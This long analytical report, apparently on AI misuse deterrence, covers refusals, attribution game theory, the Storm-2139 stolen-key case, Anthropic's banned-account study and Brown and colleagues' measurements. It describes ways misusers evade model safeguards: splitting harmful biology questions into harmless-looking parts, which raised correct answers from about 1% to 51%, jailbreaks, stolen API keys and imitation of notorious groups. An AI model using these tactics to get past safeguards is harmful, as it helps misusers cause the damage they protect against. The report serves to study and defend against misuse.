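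The test covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse its designers listed. The requests came from testers rather than terrorists, and a real terrorist would probably try more than once, so the share of harmful answers is likely an underestimate. The averages also count every model equally, although misusers surely use some more than others.

A model that agrees to help may also be bad at helping. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights at the end of July 2026. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. On a cyberattack with 32 steps, it got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems got to step 28.5. A misuser who moves to it from the best closed model would lose a good deal of capability, and an attack that stalls halfway may achieve nothing. He would also need somebody to host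 the model, because it is much too large for a home computer.

A misuser who runs an open model on his own hardware has no account to ban and no provider who can read his logs, so his risk of a penalty is much lower. For the man in the previous section, an attempt on the restricted model was worth 5. Suppose an open model reliably gives him help worth 25, a quarter of what the restricted model's help is worth, and requires effort that he counts as a loss of 15, with no risk of a penalty. Using the open model is then worth 10 to him, so he prefers it even though it is weaker.

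### What a few months are worth

Open models improve, so an alternative that is poor today may be good enough next year. If open models without refusals match a closed model's harmful skills six months after its release, the closed model's refusals can keep those skills from misusers for only six months.

In the previous section's made-up table, safeguards prevented 0.265 successes a year. Over a six-month lag, that is roughly 0.13 successes, or about $13 million of damage prevented. Over a two-month lag, it is about $4.4 million.

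This is too high if misusers can already get partial help from weaker models during the six months. It may be too low if defenders use the time well. A hospital that sets up proper backups in that time is less vulnerable to ransomware afterwards, and a software company can use the stronger model to find and fix its own flaws before misusers have anything as good. Defenders can do less with the time when the danger is a recipe for a weapon, because the recipe will work just as well six months later unless someone has prepared a defence against that particular weapon.

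The misuser's deadline also matters. Several of the influence operations Anthropic describes were timed to national elections. If a refusal delays such an operation until after the vote, it does nearly as much good as stopping the operation would.

The benefit also recurs if the best closed models keep improving and the lag stays at six months, because misusers then always have to work with models that are six months behind. Each year, refusals would prevent the extra harm that people could do with the newest models compared with those from six months earlier. This benefit could be large when capabilities are improving quickly, but it would disappear if a developer published the weights of a leading model whose refusals were easy to remove.

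### Experiments that count the people who stop

Researchers who study sexual offending can observe people who turn back. They set up a fake website, show a warning to some of the people who try to visit it, chosen at random, and record both those who leave and those who continue. Because the choice is random, any difference between warned and unwarned visitors beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the warning.

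In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) tested warning messages on a site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, which stood in for child sexual abuse material for legal and ethical reasons. Social media advertising attracted Australian men aged 18 to 30, who did not know they were in a study, and the researchers randomly assigned 419 people to one of five conditions. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, rates such messages "effective" on the basis of more than one study.

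*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* reports a similar trial with 528 men aged 18 to 32. Its fake site offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. One group went straight to the landing page. A second group read a warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and a third saw the same warning with an animation.

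In the group that saw no warning, 60% tried to go further and the other 40% left. Without this comparison group, the researchers might have concluded that the warnings deterred every man who left. An AI provider makes the same mistake if it assumes that a refusal deterred everyone who stopped asking afterward. Some people stop because they lose interest or were only testing the model.

The trials can also compare one message with another. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* divided 474 men into four groups. There were 100 men in the control group, 117 who saw a deterrent warning with an image, 120 who saw a message about therapy without an image, and 137 who saw one with an image. With groups of this size, a trial can reliably detect only differences of around 19 percentage points or more. AI providers have far more users, so they could detect much smaller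 differences.

A provider could not ethically copy the design exactly, since it would have to answer half of its requests for ransomware. But it could refuse them all and vary the wording at random. Some users would see a plain refusal, others a refusal with a warning about the law, and others a refusal with an offer of help. The provider would then count how many in each group tried again. This would measure only the effect of the message, not the effect of refusing, but we would still learn much more than we can from case studies.

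The results of the pornography trials may not carry over to AI. Unlike a warning, a refusal does not leave the person free to go on, and some people may take it as a challenge. The men in the trials had responded to advertising and were looking for something that could be legal, so they probably have more in common with a curious novice than with Zhipu or a Chinese police unit.

The trials also counted visits to only one site, so they would not have detected displacement, such as a man turning back and opening a different site a minute later. Criminologists call the opposite effect a diffusion of benefits, which occurs when a measure reduces crime in places it does not cover. For example, burglars may avoid the streets around a new camera because they don't know its range.

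A refusal could lead a misuser to give up or to try another model. A novice whom Claude refuses may assume that every chatbot will refuse him, or that somebody is now watching, and drop the idea. Zhipu's employees compared the safeguards on several models, so they would not have assumed that every chatbot would refuse. The search-engine study in the previous section is one reason not to be optimistic, because the benefit did not spread to Yandex.

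Figures from several providers could show which effect is larger. Suppose harmful requests to one model fall by 40 after a new safeguard. If harmful requests to other models rise by 10 as a result, a quarter of the fall was displacement, and the safeguard prevented 30 requests. If they fall by 5 instead, it prevented 45. A provider that looks only at its own traffic will see a fall of 40 in both cases.

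## How does doubt about who is responsible weaken deterrence?

A provider that refuses a misuser can also ban him or report him to the police. In the earlier example, a chance q = 0.1 of a penalty S = 50 lowered the value of his attempt by 5. If the provider caught and punished every misuser, q would be 1 and the value would fall by 50.

Doubt about who is responsible lowers q. Suppose a provider notices 60% of the ransomware requests that get past its filters, traces half of those to the right person, and bans everyone it traces. Each guilty person then has a 30% chance of a ban. Threatening something worse than a ban would raise S, but each would still have a 70% chance of escaping it.

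Punishing innocent people also weakens the threat. Suppose the provider in the original example bans 4% of its honest customers by mistake. If the man with the hospital plan is already a customer, he has a 4% chance of a ban if he behaves and a 10% chance if he makes the attempt. Only the extra 6 percentage points can deter him, and they reduce the attempt's value relative to behaving by 3 rather than 5. If his alternative is worth 6 without the risk of a ban, he would have chosen it over an attempt worth 5. The risk of a mistaken ban lowers the alternative's value to 4, so he now makes the attempt.

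Writers on cyber conflict had long recognised that doubt about who carried out an attack reduces the penalty an attacker can expect. Baliga and colleagues showed that this doubt also links otherwise unconnected attackers, because suspicion of one makes the others less likely to be blamed.

### The model

One defender faces n attackers. With probability γ, a randomly chosen attacker gets an opportunity, and he either attacks or holds back. The defender can't see what he did, but she receives a signal, which stands for everything she knows about a possible attack: which systems it hit, where the servers were, the language and style of any malicious code. One possible signal is "business as usual". She then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

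An attacker gains x_i from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him, so x_i is his gain relative to his loss from retaliation. The defender loses K if somebody attacks her. Retaliating against a guilty attacker gives her y_i, perhaps because it stops the attack or builds her reputation. Retaliating against an innocent one gives her y_i − 1, which is a loss. Each player knows their own x or y, and the others know only how likely the different values are.

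Several letters mean something different here from what they meant in the earlier formulas:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of attackers |
| γ | Chance that one of them gets an opportunity |
| p_i | Chance that attacker i attacks when he has an opportunity |
| s | The signal the defender receives |
| π_i^s | Chance of signal s if attacker i attacked |
| π_0^s | Chance of signal s if nobody attacked |
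| r_i^s | Chance that the defender retaliates against i after signal s |
| x_i* | The gain above which attacker i attacks |
| β_i^s | How likely the defender thinks it is, after signal s, that i attacked |

The attacker compares what he gains with how much an attack adds to his risk of retaliation. He attacks if x_i is greater than

x_i* = Σ_s (π_i^s − π_0^s) r_i^s

For each signal, we multiply how much his attack raises its probability by the chance that the defender then retaliates against him, and we add up the results. The π_0^s term has the same role as the 4% of mistaken bans, because retaliation that he would have suffered anyway does not deter him.

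The defender works out who is to blame from the signal and from how often she expects each attacker to attack:

β_i^s = γ p_i π_i^s / [n π_0^s + γ Σ_j p_j (π_j^s − π_0^s)]

Here j runs over all the attackers. If we divide the top and bottom by n, the top is the chance that i had an opportunity, took it and produced signal s, and the bottom is the chance of signal s from any cause, including a false alarm. She retaliates against i if y_i is greater than 1 − β_i^s, the chance that he is innocent. With y_i = 1/4, she has to be more than 75% sure that he attacked.

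Baliga and colleagues assume that an attack never makes an alert less likely and that the defender never retaliates when the signal indicates business as usual. Under these assumptions, they prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. Economists' models of crime waves, by contrast, can settle at either a high or a low level of crime.

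### How one attacker gives another cover

Take two hacking groups, with γ = 1 so that one of them always has an opportunity. There are no false alarms, and the same signal follows 60% of either group's attacks. If both groups attack with probability 0.3, the defender's suspicion of group 2 after the signal is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 50%

Now group 1 becomes more active and attacks with probability 0.6. Group 2 has not changed, but the defender's suspicion of it falls to

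(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 33%

Suppose for simplicity that the chance of punishment after the signal equals the defender's suspicion. (In the paper, the chance depends on how the defender's y varies.) Group 2's expected penalty for attacking was 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 and is now 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20. Group 2 will therefore attack for a gain of 0.25, which was too small to justify an attack before.

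Group 2's chance of punishment in each round stays at 9% after the change because the defender has more attacks to respond to. But the share of that punishment that is for group 1's attacks rises from half to two-thirds. Group 2 can't avoid that punishment by behaving well, so restraint reduces its risk of punishment by less than before, and it attacks more.

This is only one step toward the equilibrium. If group 2 raises its attack probability to 0.4, suspicion of group 1 falls from 67% to 60%. Group 1's expected penalty then drops from 0.40 to 0.36, which may tempt it to attack more. Suspicion of group 2 goes back up to 40%, which limits how much more it will attack. Once both groups stop adjusting, neither attacks less than it did at the start.

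When group 1 attacks often, the defender is more likely to blame it for group 2's attacks. Group 1 might have become more active because it found a jailbreak, which raises its gain from each attempt. Group 2 can benefit without knowing that the jailbreak exists, as long as it knows whom the defender will blame. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga says that if the United States has come to expect Russian attacks, China, or even France, could attack and expect the Americans to suspect Russia.

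The same reasoning makes it risky to ignore a quiet attacker. If the defender blamed group 1 for every attack, group 2 could attack without facing retaliation. In equilibrium, naturally aggressive attackers still attack more than the others when the defender can detect and identify them all equally well. But the gap is smaller than their motives alone would produce, because the aggressive attackers face more retaliation and the others can expect some of their own attacks to be blamed on the aggressive ones.

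### When better attribution helps, and when it backfires

Baliga and colleagues found that some improvements in the defender's information always reduce attacks or leave them unchanged, while others can increase them.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She detects more attacks, and always identifies the newly detected culprits | Never rise | Guilty attackers face more retaliation and innocent ones don't |
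| She has fewer false alarms | Never rise | Every alert becomes stronger evidence |
| She detects more attacks of all kinds, and identifies culprits as well as before | Never rise | A given alert is more likely to be real |
| She misses attacks that she used to notice but could not pin on the culprit | Never rise | Ambiguous alerts no longer weaken the evidence against other attackers |
| She detects more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify | Can rise | The new alerts make it harder to blame anyone |
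| She gets better evidence where she already had enough to retaliate | Can rise | Her remaining evidence becomes less convincing |

The fourth row looks odd because it treats knowing less as an improvement. In the model, the defender uses an alert only to decide whom to punish, so an alert that can't lead to the right culprit is worse than none. A real provider also uses alerts to find and fix the weakness that a misuser exploited, so it would usually be foolish for a provider to stop looking for misuse just because it can't identify the misuser.

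Two examples in the paper show how an improvement can backfire. In one, Iran defends against possible attacks by Israel and Saudi Arabia. Each country has an opportunity to attack a third of the time, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Iran notices two-thirds of each country's attacks. Of those it notices, the Israeli attacks always look Israeli, while half of the Saudi ones look Saudi and half look Israeli. At first, Israel attacks at 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 1/2. Iran is then 76% sure that Israel was responsible when an attack looks Israeli, and certain that Saudi Arabia was when it looks Saudi, so it retaliates in both cases.

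Iran then starts to detect the third of Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but those attacks look Saudi. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran is now only 38% sure that Saudi Arabia was responsible and 62% sure that Israel was, so it retaliates against neither. Saudi Arabia no longer faces retaliation, so it attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are then Saudi, and Iran's confidence that Israel was responsible for them falls from 76% to 62%. Iran stops retaliating for those attacks too, so Israel also attacks at every opportunity. The two countries' attack probabilities rise from 4/5 and 1/2 to 1, even though Iran now detects more attacks.

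The other example has only one possible attacker, North Korea, so the United States cannot mistake one attacker for another. An alert follows three-quarters of North Korea's attacks, but false alarms also occur in a quarter of the periods without an attack. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked, and North Korea's gain from an attack is a third of its loss from retaliation. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks with probability 1/4, so the chance that an alert reflects a real attack is exactly 50%, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of alerts.

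The Americans then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of the attacks. An alert with the snippet now proves that North Korea attacked, but an alert without it is weaker evidence than before, because a real attack might have contained the snippet. If North Korea still attacked with probability 1/4, there would be only a 40% chance that it was behind an alert without the snippet, and the United States would not retaliate. North Korea would then face retaliation for only a quarter of its attacks, which isn't enough to outweigh a gain of a third. It therefore attacks more often, until its probability of attacking reaches 1/3 and the chance that it was behind an alert without the snippet is back to 50%.

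These examples prove that backfiring is possible, but they don't establish how common it is. Baliga and colleagues argue that seeking too much certainty is usually a mistake for deterrence, because a defender who is almost sure already retaliates nearly every time. Better evidence may still be worth having because it spares innocent people.

### Posing as a notorious attacker

Attackers can also hide by deliberately imitating another attacker, which is called a false-flag operation. According to American authorities, the Russian military agency GRU attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a believable culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures.

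Baliga and colleagues extended their model to let one attacker imitate any of the others. Other things being equal, the imitator prefers to pose as someone who attacks often and is easy to imitate. More surprisingly, he also prefers someone whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. That attacker's real attacks nearly always leave evidence pointing to him, so such evidence is very convincing and the imitator is unlikely to be suspected.

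The person being imitated may also benefit, because he can claim that somebody framed him. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks, an episode known as Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been private Chinese citizens or another state. According to Kellogg Insight, this doubt is why the United States did not retaliate.

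An AI misuser could try to make the provider blame somebody else by using a stolen account or copying the habits of a well-known group. The misuser gains the most from this when the provider has already said publicly whom it is watching.

### Committing in advance

Retaliation can't undo an attack, so once one has happened, the defender weighs only the benefit of hitting the right attacker against the harm of hitting the wrong one. If she can commit to a policy beforehand, for instance by publishing a doctrine that her officers must follow, she can also consider how it changes attackers' decisions. Baliga and colleagues show that every attacker then attacks less often, or at least no more often.

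Retaliating more after every signal is not the best policy. In the paper's example, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time, and his gain from attacking is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1. A weak alert occurs a third of the time whether or not he attacks, so it gives no evidence about whether he did. A strong alert occurs half the time when he attacks and a sixth of the time when he doesn't.

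Without commitment, the defender retaliates after half of the weak alerts and half of the strong ones. She responds even to the weak alerts, which are worthless, because attacks are so common that one is quite likely in those cases too. Attacking therefore raises the attacker's risk of retaliation by (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 = 1/6. This is less than even the smaller of his possible gains, so he attacks at every opportunity.

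With commitment, she ignores weak alerts and retaliates after three-quarters of strong ones. His extra risk rises to (1/2 − 1/6) × 3/4 = 1/4, just enough to deter him when his gain is small. He now attacks at half of his opportunities instead of all of them. (The paper's figure for attacks under commitment is 1/4, which also counts the periods when he has no opportunity.)

Commitment also changes whom the defender should threaten. Her extra reason to retaliate against attacker i after signal s is proportional to

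f_i(x_i*) (π_i^s − π_0^s) l_i

where f_i(x_i*) measures how likely i's gain is to be close to his cutoff, the bracket is how strongly the signal implicates him, and l_i is what an attack by him costs her. His general aggressiveness does not appear. An attacker who would go ahead whatever the threat is a poor target, and so is one whose attacks nobody can trace. The best targets are attackers who are close to giving up and easy to identify.

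In 2018, the US Department of Defense narrowed its cyber strategy to focus mainly on China and Russia. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* argues that this encourages other countries to attack, which makes it easier for China and Russia to hide their own attacks. A strategy of threatening whoever is easiest to deter might target only one of those two countries, or neither.

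Commitment also weakens the link between attackers. Suppose group 1 becomes more active and the defender directs more of her retaliation at it. An attack by group 2 then harms her more, because she is likely to respond by wrongly retaliating against group 1. This gives her a new reason to deter group 2, and she will act on it if she can commit. A rise in one group's attacks may therefore still increase everyone else's, but it does not always do so.

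An AI provider could make this kind of commitment by publishing what evidence leads to a ban and applying that rule every time, even when the misuser is a large customer. If the example is a guide, the provider should promise to impose penalties when the evidence is strong and not to impose them when it is weak.

### Refusals without a culprit

Applying these results to AI is an inference, although Baliga and colleagues think the model fits other situations in which someone has to choose between suspects, such as a court trying a crime or a regulator tracing pollution.

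Bans and prosecutions require someone to identify the culprit, but refusals don't. If a notorious group attracts the provider's attention, the man with the hospital plan is less likely to be punished (q falls), but the model still refuses him as often as before. Halving q from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the value of his attempt from 5 to 7.5. The same change raises the value by only 0.25 for somebody who can easily replace a banned account and loses little if punished (S = 5).

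The suspicion route therefore matters most where deterrence relied heavily on punishment. If refusals were good enough, a provider might not need attribution at all. However, the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that strategies relying mainly on defence and resilience are proving inadequate in cybersecurity. AI refusals could work better or worse than network defences, but the failures described in the previous section are a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

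Refusals can also affect suspicion indirectly. Baliga and colleagues note that better defences change what an attacker stands to gain. If refusals lower group 1's attack probability from 0.6 back to 0.3, suspicion of group 2 rises from 33% to 50%. Blocking a group that attacks often therefore strengthens the threat of punishment against every group that investigators might confuse with it. A jailbreak that lets the blocked group resume frequent attacks weakens that threat, even if the group never shares the jailbreak.

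Some safeguards depend on who the user is, so shifting suspicion away from a group can directly weaken the refusals it faces. Suppose a provider applies a stricter filter to any group it considers at least 40% likely to be responsible. If group 1's activity lowers suspicion of group 2 from 50% to 33%, group 2 moves from the strict filter to the ordinary one. Misuse then becomes both safer and easier for group 2.

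All this requires several suspects who could be mistaken for one another. If a provider's records show that an account asked for ransomware, the provider can ban that account, and its user can't escape blame by pointing to someone else's bad reputation. Investigators face several suspects when they start from the harm. For example, when a hospital finds its files locked, the police have to work out which of several gangs did it and whether an AI model helped. The same problem can arise when many people share one account. How often providers face each situation depends on what they can observe.

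### How sure a provider has to be

The more the defender in the model dislikes punishing innocent people, the surer she has to be of who is responsible before she punishes anyone. An AI provider can reasonably demand less certainty for a refusal than for a ban, because a mistaken refusal wastes a few minutes of an honest user's time, while a mistaken ban could put them out of business.

Suppose 1% of users are misusers, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. A flagged user then has only about a 15% chance of being a misuser. That may be high enough to justify refusing a request for ransomware, but it is far too low to justify a ban. If the provider cuts false alarms from 5% to 0.25% and still catches 90% of misusers, the chance rises to 78%, which is high enough for a provider that bans people when it is more than 75% sure.

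The provider could also keep a cautious filter, like the one on Fable 5, for refusals, but require stronger evidence before banning a user. This would reduce mistaken bans, which weaken deterrence, without increasing the number of dangerous requests that get through.

Baliga and colleagues show that, in their model, giving the defender a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence. When she is unsure who is guilty, she may use the mild option where she would otherwise have used the harsh one. Adding a more destructive option never weakens deterrence and can strengthen it.

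Temporary suspensions, like those in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical design, could weaken deterrence if reviewers use them in place of bans. If reviewers instead suspend people they would otherwise have left alone, a penalty becomes more certain, which should strengthen deterrence if Nagin's conclusion about crime carries over to AI misuse. A provider could find out which is happening by comparing the number of bans before and after it introduces suspensions.

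### What attackers have to know

Attackers in the model know how good the defender's information is. In the North Korean example, attacks rise only because North Korea realises that an alert without the snippet has become less convincing. If the defender improves her information secretly, she can only gain, because the attackers don't adjust. Baliga and colleagues expect the model's effects, including the harmful ones, to persist when attackers observe her information imperfectly.

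Many AI misusers probably know very little about how a provider detects them, so improvements are less likely to backfire in this way. Suspicion of another group can weaken deterrence without as much knowledge, because Group 2 only has to believe that the provider will blame someone else. It might learn this from the provider's threat reports. A report that names a very active group may deter that group's members but reassure anyone who could be mistaken for them.

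The effect also depends on attackers responding sensibly to what they know. State agencies and professional gangs may well consider whom investigators will blame, but a novice working alone probably doesn't, and he may badly misjudge the risk of punishment if he thinks about it at all. Small changes in suspicion may affect amateurs as little as the higher perceived risk of jail affected the young men in Hjalmarsson's study.

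A provider may also be less reluctant to punish innocent people than the defender in the model. If it bans anyone it thinks is at least 30% likely to be guilty, it bans group 2 whether suspicion is 50% or 33%, so the presence of group 1 doesn't protect group 2 from a ban. But at least some bans then fall on innocent people, which weakens deterrence in another way, as the example of the man with the 4% risk showed.

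### Threats that nobody can check

A defender might try to make up for poor attribution by threatening strong retaliation. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, studied this in a model with only one attacker, who therefore can't hide among other suspects. The attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak at retaliating. Before the attacker decides what to do, the defender can freely claim to be either, without proof.

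The defender can't always tell the truth in equilibrium, because she would sometimes gain by lying if the attacker fully believed her. But partly honest talk can still reduce attacks if a strong defender always claims strength and a weak one sometimes falsely claims it too. In a numerical example from an earlier version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), this lowers the probability of attack from 0.772 to 0.715.

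The drop in attacks comes from the defender's admissions of weakness. After one, the attacker attacks much less often than he would if her claims told him nothing, while after a claim of strength he attacks slightly more often. In this equilibrium, a defender who has admitted weakness retaliates only when she sees signs of an attack, but one who has claimed strength retaliates whatever the evidence shows, so holding back doesn't spare the attacker.

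In another numerical case, talk raises the attack probability from 0.260 to 0.729, but the defender ends up slightly better off, with a payoff of −0.249 instead of −0.260. When attacks are common, she retaliates wrongly less often, and more of the attacks come when she is strong and gains most from retaliating. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence".

An AI provider should be wary of this result because it assumes that the defender is also the victim. When somebody uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm. A policy that made the provider's bans more accurate by encouraging misuse could therefore look successful to the provider while seriously harming others.

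A defender could try to prove her strength, but in cyber conflict this can backfire. An article in War on the Rocks explains that showing a weapon lets opponents patch the weakness it exploits. Similarly, if an AI provider explains exactly how it caught a misuser, its threat becomes more believable, but other misusers learn what to avoid.

### Looking for cover in the data

The evidence for the suspicion route comes mostly from formal models. The Olympics attack and similar cases show that attackers do hide behind notorious actors, but not how many attacks would not have happened without that cover. Healey (2024) argues that researchers should be able to measure whether cyber deterrence works, because states attack each other's networks repeatedly, whereas nuclear deterrence can be observed only when it fails. He also wants them to separate the effects of deterrence from those of better defences.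 An AI provider that strengthens its refusals and its detection in the same month will have trouble separating these effects.

To look for the suspicion route, a provider would need a period in which one well-known group became much more active. Suppose that group's misuse doubles after the release of a new model, and misuse by less well-known groups rises by 20%. The less well-known groups may have gained cover, or they may have found the new model more useful. Cover would help only groups that investigators might confuse with the well-known one, so if cover explains the rise, misuse should increase more among those groups than among groups with a different language and different methods.

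## How well can providers tell who is misusing a model?

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was making forbidden images with its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. The requests carried several customers' API keys, which are secret codes that a customer's software sends with each request to identify its account. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had stolen the keys, so banning the accounts would have punished the victims.

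Microsoft could see that the images broke its rules and whose keys the requests used, but it did not know who had asked for them. Attribution involves four separate questions:

- Was the request harmful?
- Which account sent it?
- Who controls the account?
- Did the model's help contribute to a later harm?

A provider nearly always knows which account sent a request, because its service requires a login or a key. It is harder to identify the person behind the account and to find out what harm the model's help led to. A model can refuse a request without knowing who sent it, but a prosecutor needs a named person and may also need to show that harm.

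### Who holds the evidence

Providers, victims and the police each hold part of the answer.

| Question | Provider | Victim | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the request harmful? | The request, the answer and any classifier flags | Usually nothing | Chats on a seized device, or the provider's records |
| Which account sent it? | The login or key behind each request | Nothing, unless the thief used the victim's own account | The provider's records |
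| Who controls the account? | Sign-up details, payments and network addresses | Perhaps a ransom note or a payment address | Bank records, seized devices and witnesses |
| Did the help contribute to harm? | What the model supplied, but often not what happened next | The damage and any malicious code left behind | Both halves, if they can obtain them |

Providers may not keep records for long. Microsoft stores requests and answers on its Azure service for up to 30 days, and its reviewers can read only what its monitoring system has flagged. It also lets some approved customers with confidential data switch the monitoring off, and then stores none of their requests or answers. If a criminal gets help with ransomware in January and uses it on a hospital in March, the provider may have deleted the conversation before anyone looks for it.

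The police also have to know which company to ask. A hospital usually can't tell from a piece of ransomware whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* says the company will disclose user data only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury.

Even when the attacker is known, the model's contribution can be unclear. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes an attacker who detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attack left one person dead and seven injured. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He could probably have found the answer to at least the fireworks question with a search engine.

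Suppose that 30% of attacks of some kind succeed without a model's help and 50% succeed with it. Out of 100 attackers who get help, 50 succeed, and about 30 of those would have succeeded anyway. The other 20, or 40% of the successful attackers, needed the model's help. Experiments on uplift could estimate that share, which would help a provider decide what to refuse, but nobody can say whether a particular attack would have succeeded without the model.

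### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers chose these from the accounts banned in that period because there was enough detail about what each user had done. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

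They then gave each account a risk score out of 100:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's bad intentions were, how skilled he was and how he tried to avoid detection. Claude itself graded the skill from the user's requests and use of tools.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could help with the requested harm and how much the user could automate through the interface he chose.
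- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the actual or possible consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators.

The researchers add these points together. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply the factors, so a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. If a user has clearly built working malware but nobody knows whether he ever used it, he might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Adding these gives 60, while multiplying them gives zero. Guru and colleagues wanted such cases to remain visible. They accept that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

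The signs that investigators usually rely on were only weakly related to risk. A user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques they used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between accounts. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but so did some low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out much of the attack by itself.

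The strongest single sign was lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this modest gap may come from the scoring method, which gives late-stage techniques like lateral movement a high weight.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are asking for more dangerous kinds of help, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

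The study is useful for ranking people whom Anthropic has already caught. It can't show how well Anthropic tells misusers from honest users, because the sample contains no accounts that Anthropic judged to be honest. For example, 80% of the banned accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but whether using it is evidence of misuse depends on how many honest security researchers use it too. If 80% of them do, using it is no evidence of misuse, but if only 20% do, using it quadruples the odds of misuse relative to honest research.

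The sample also leaves out misusers whom Anthropic missed and those who left too little detail to study. The researchers count each account as one "actor", but one person may have controlled several accounts, and several people may have shared one.

### Stolen and resold access

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for the network behind the stolen Azure keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, and users who made the images. Many of the images were sexual and showed celebrities who had not consented.

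The network ran a server between its users and Microsoft. When a user asked for an image, Microsoft's service received a request from that server with an innocent company's key. The server kept its own log of requests, so the criminals held some of the best evidence about who had asked for what. Someone claimed in an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers that one such server had more than 3,500 users.

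In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people whose names it didn't know. The court let it seize a website the network depended on, and the case became public in January. Members of the network began to speculate about who the defendants were. Some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and in one online discussion someone claimed that a member had exposed his own name on public coding sites.

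By late February 2025, seven months after it discovered the misuse, Microsoft had named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It knew four alleged image-makers only by online aliases. Three more people, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, had used the stolen access but did not seem to have made anything forbidden. These are Microsoft's claims in a lawsuit, and a court may disagree.

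The case shows that a provider can identify people who use a stolen key, though doing so took a lawsuit, a seized website and months of work. Microsoft could justify that effort for a large network, but it would be hard to justify for one person who used a stolen key for an afternoon. The emails from suspected members are also risky evidence, because someone who fears a lawsuit has good reason to blame a rival. The same incentive leads attackers to hide behind one another in Baliga and colleagues' model.

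Thieves can also use a key stolen from one victim to attack others. Anthropic found that attackers had used a stolen key against other organisations for about three weeks. Investigators who traced those attacks to the account would have found the company whose key was stolen rather than the attackers.

### Requests that are harmful only together

Sometimes a provider knows who is using an account but can't tell that the user is doing anything wrong. The user may split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and ask about them in separate conversations. A filter that checks each request separately is unlikely to block any of them.

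Brown and colleagues measured how serious this is in the 2026 version of their paper. They had a model write difficult and harmful biology questions, then kept 50 that well-guarded models refused, that weak models got wrong, and whose answers strong models with fewer safeguards agreed on. Asking GPT-5 these questions directly produced the right answer about 1% of the time. The best jailbreak they tried raised this to 19%, and splitting the questions into parts raised it to 51%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting them raised it from 3% to 46%, about the same as the best jailbreak.

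Guessing accounts for some of these correct answers, because the questions were multiple-choice. Both models are also old, so newer ones might do better or worse. But the result suggests that a provider whose model refuses nearly every openly harmful question may still be giving a lot of harmful help.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether software could detect the divided tasks. They measured each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

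| Detector | Jailbreaks, judged one request at a time | Divided tasks, judged one request at a time | Divided tasks, judged from the user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), as released | 0.71 | 0.60 | not given |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), trained on these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70B), a larger model | not given | 0.71 | 0.86 |

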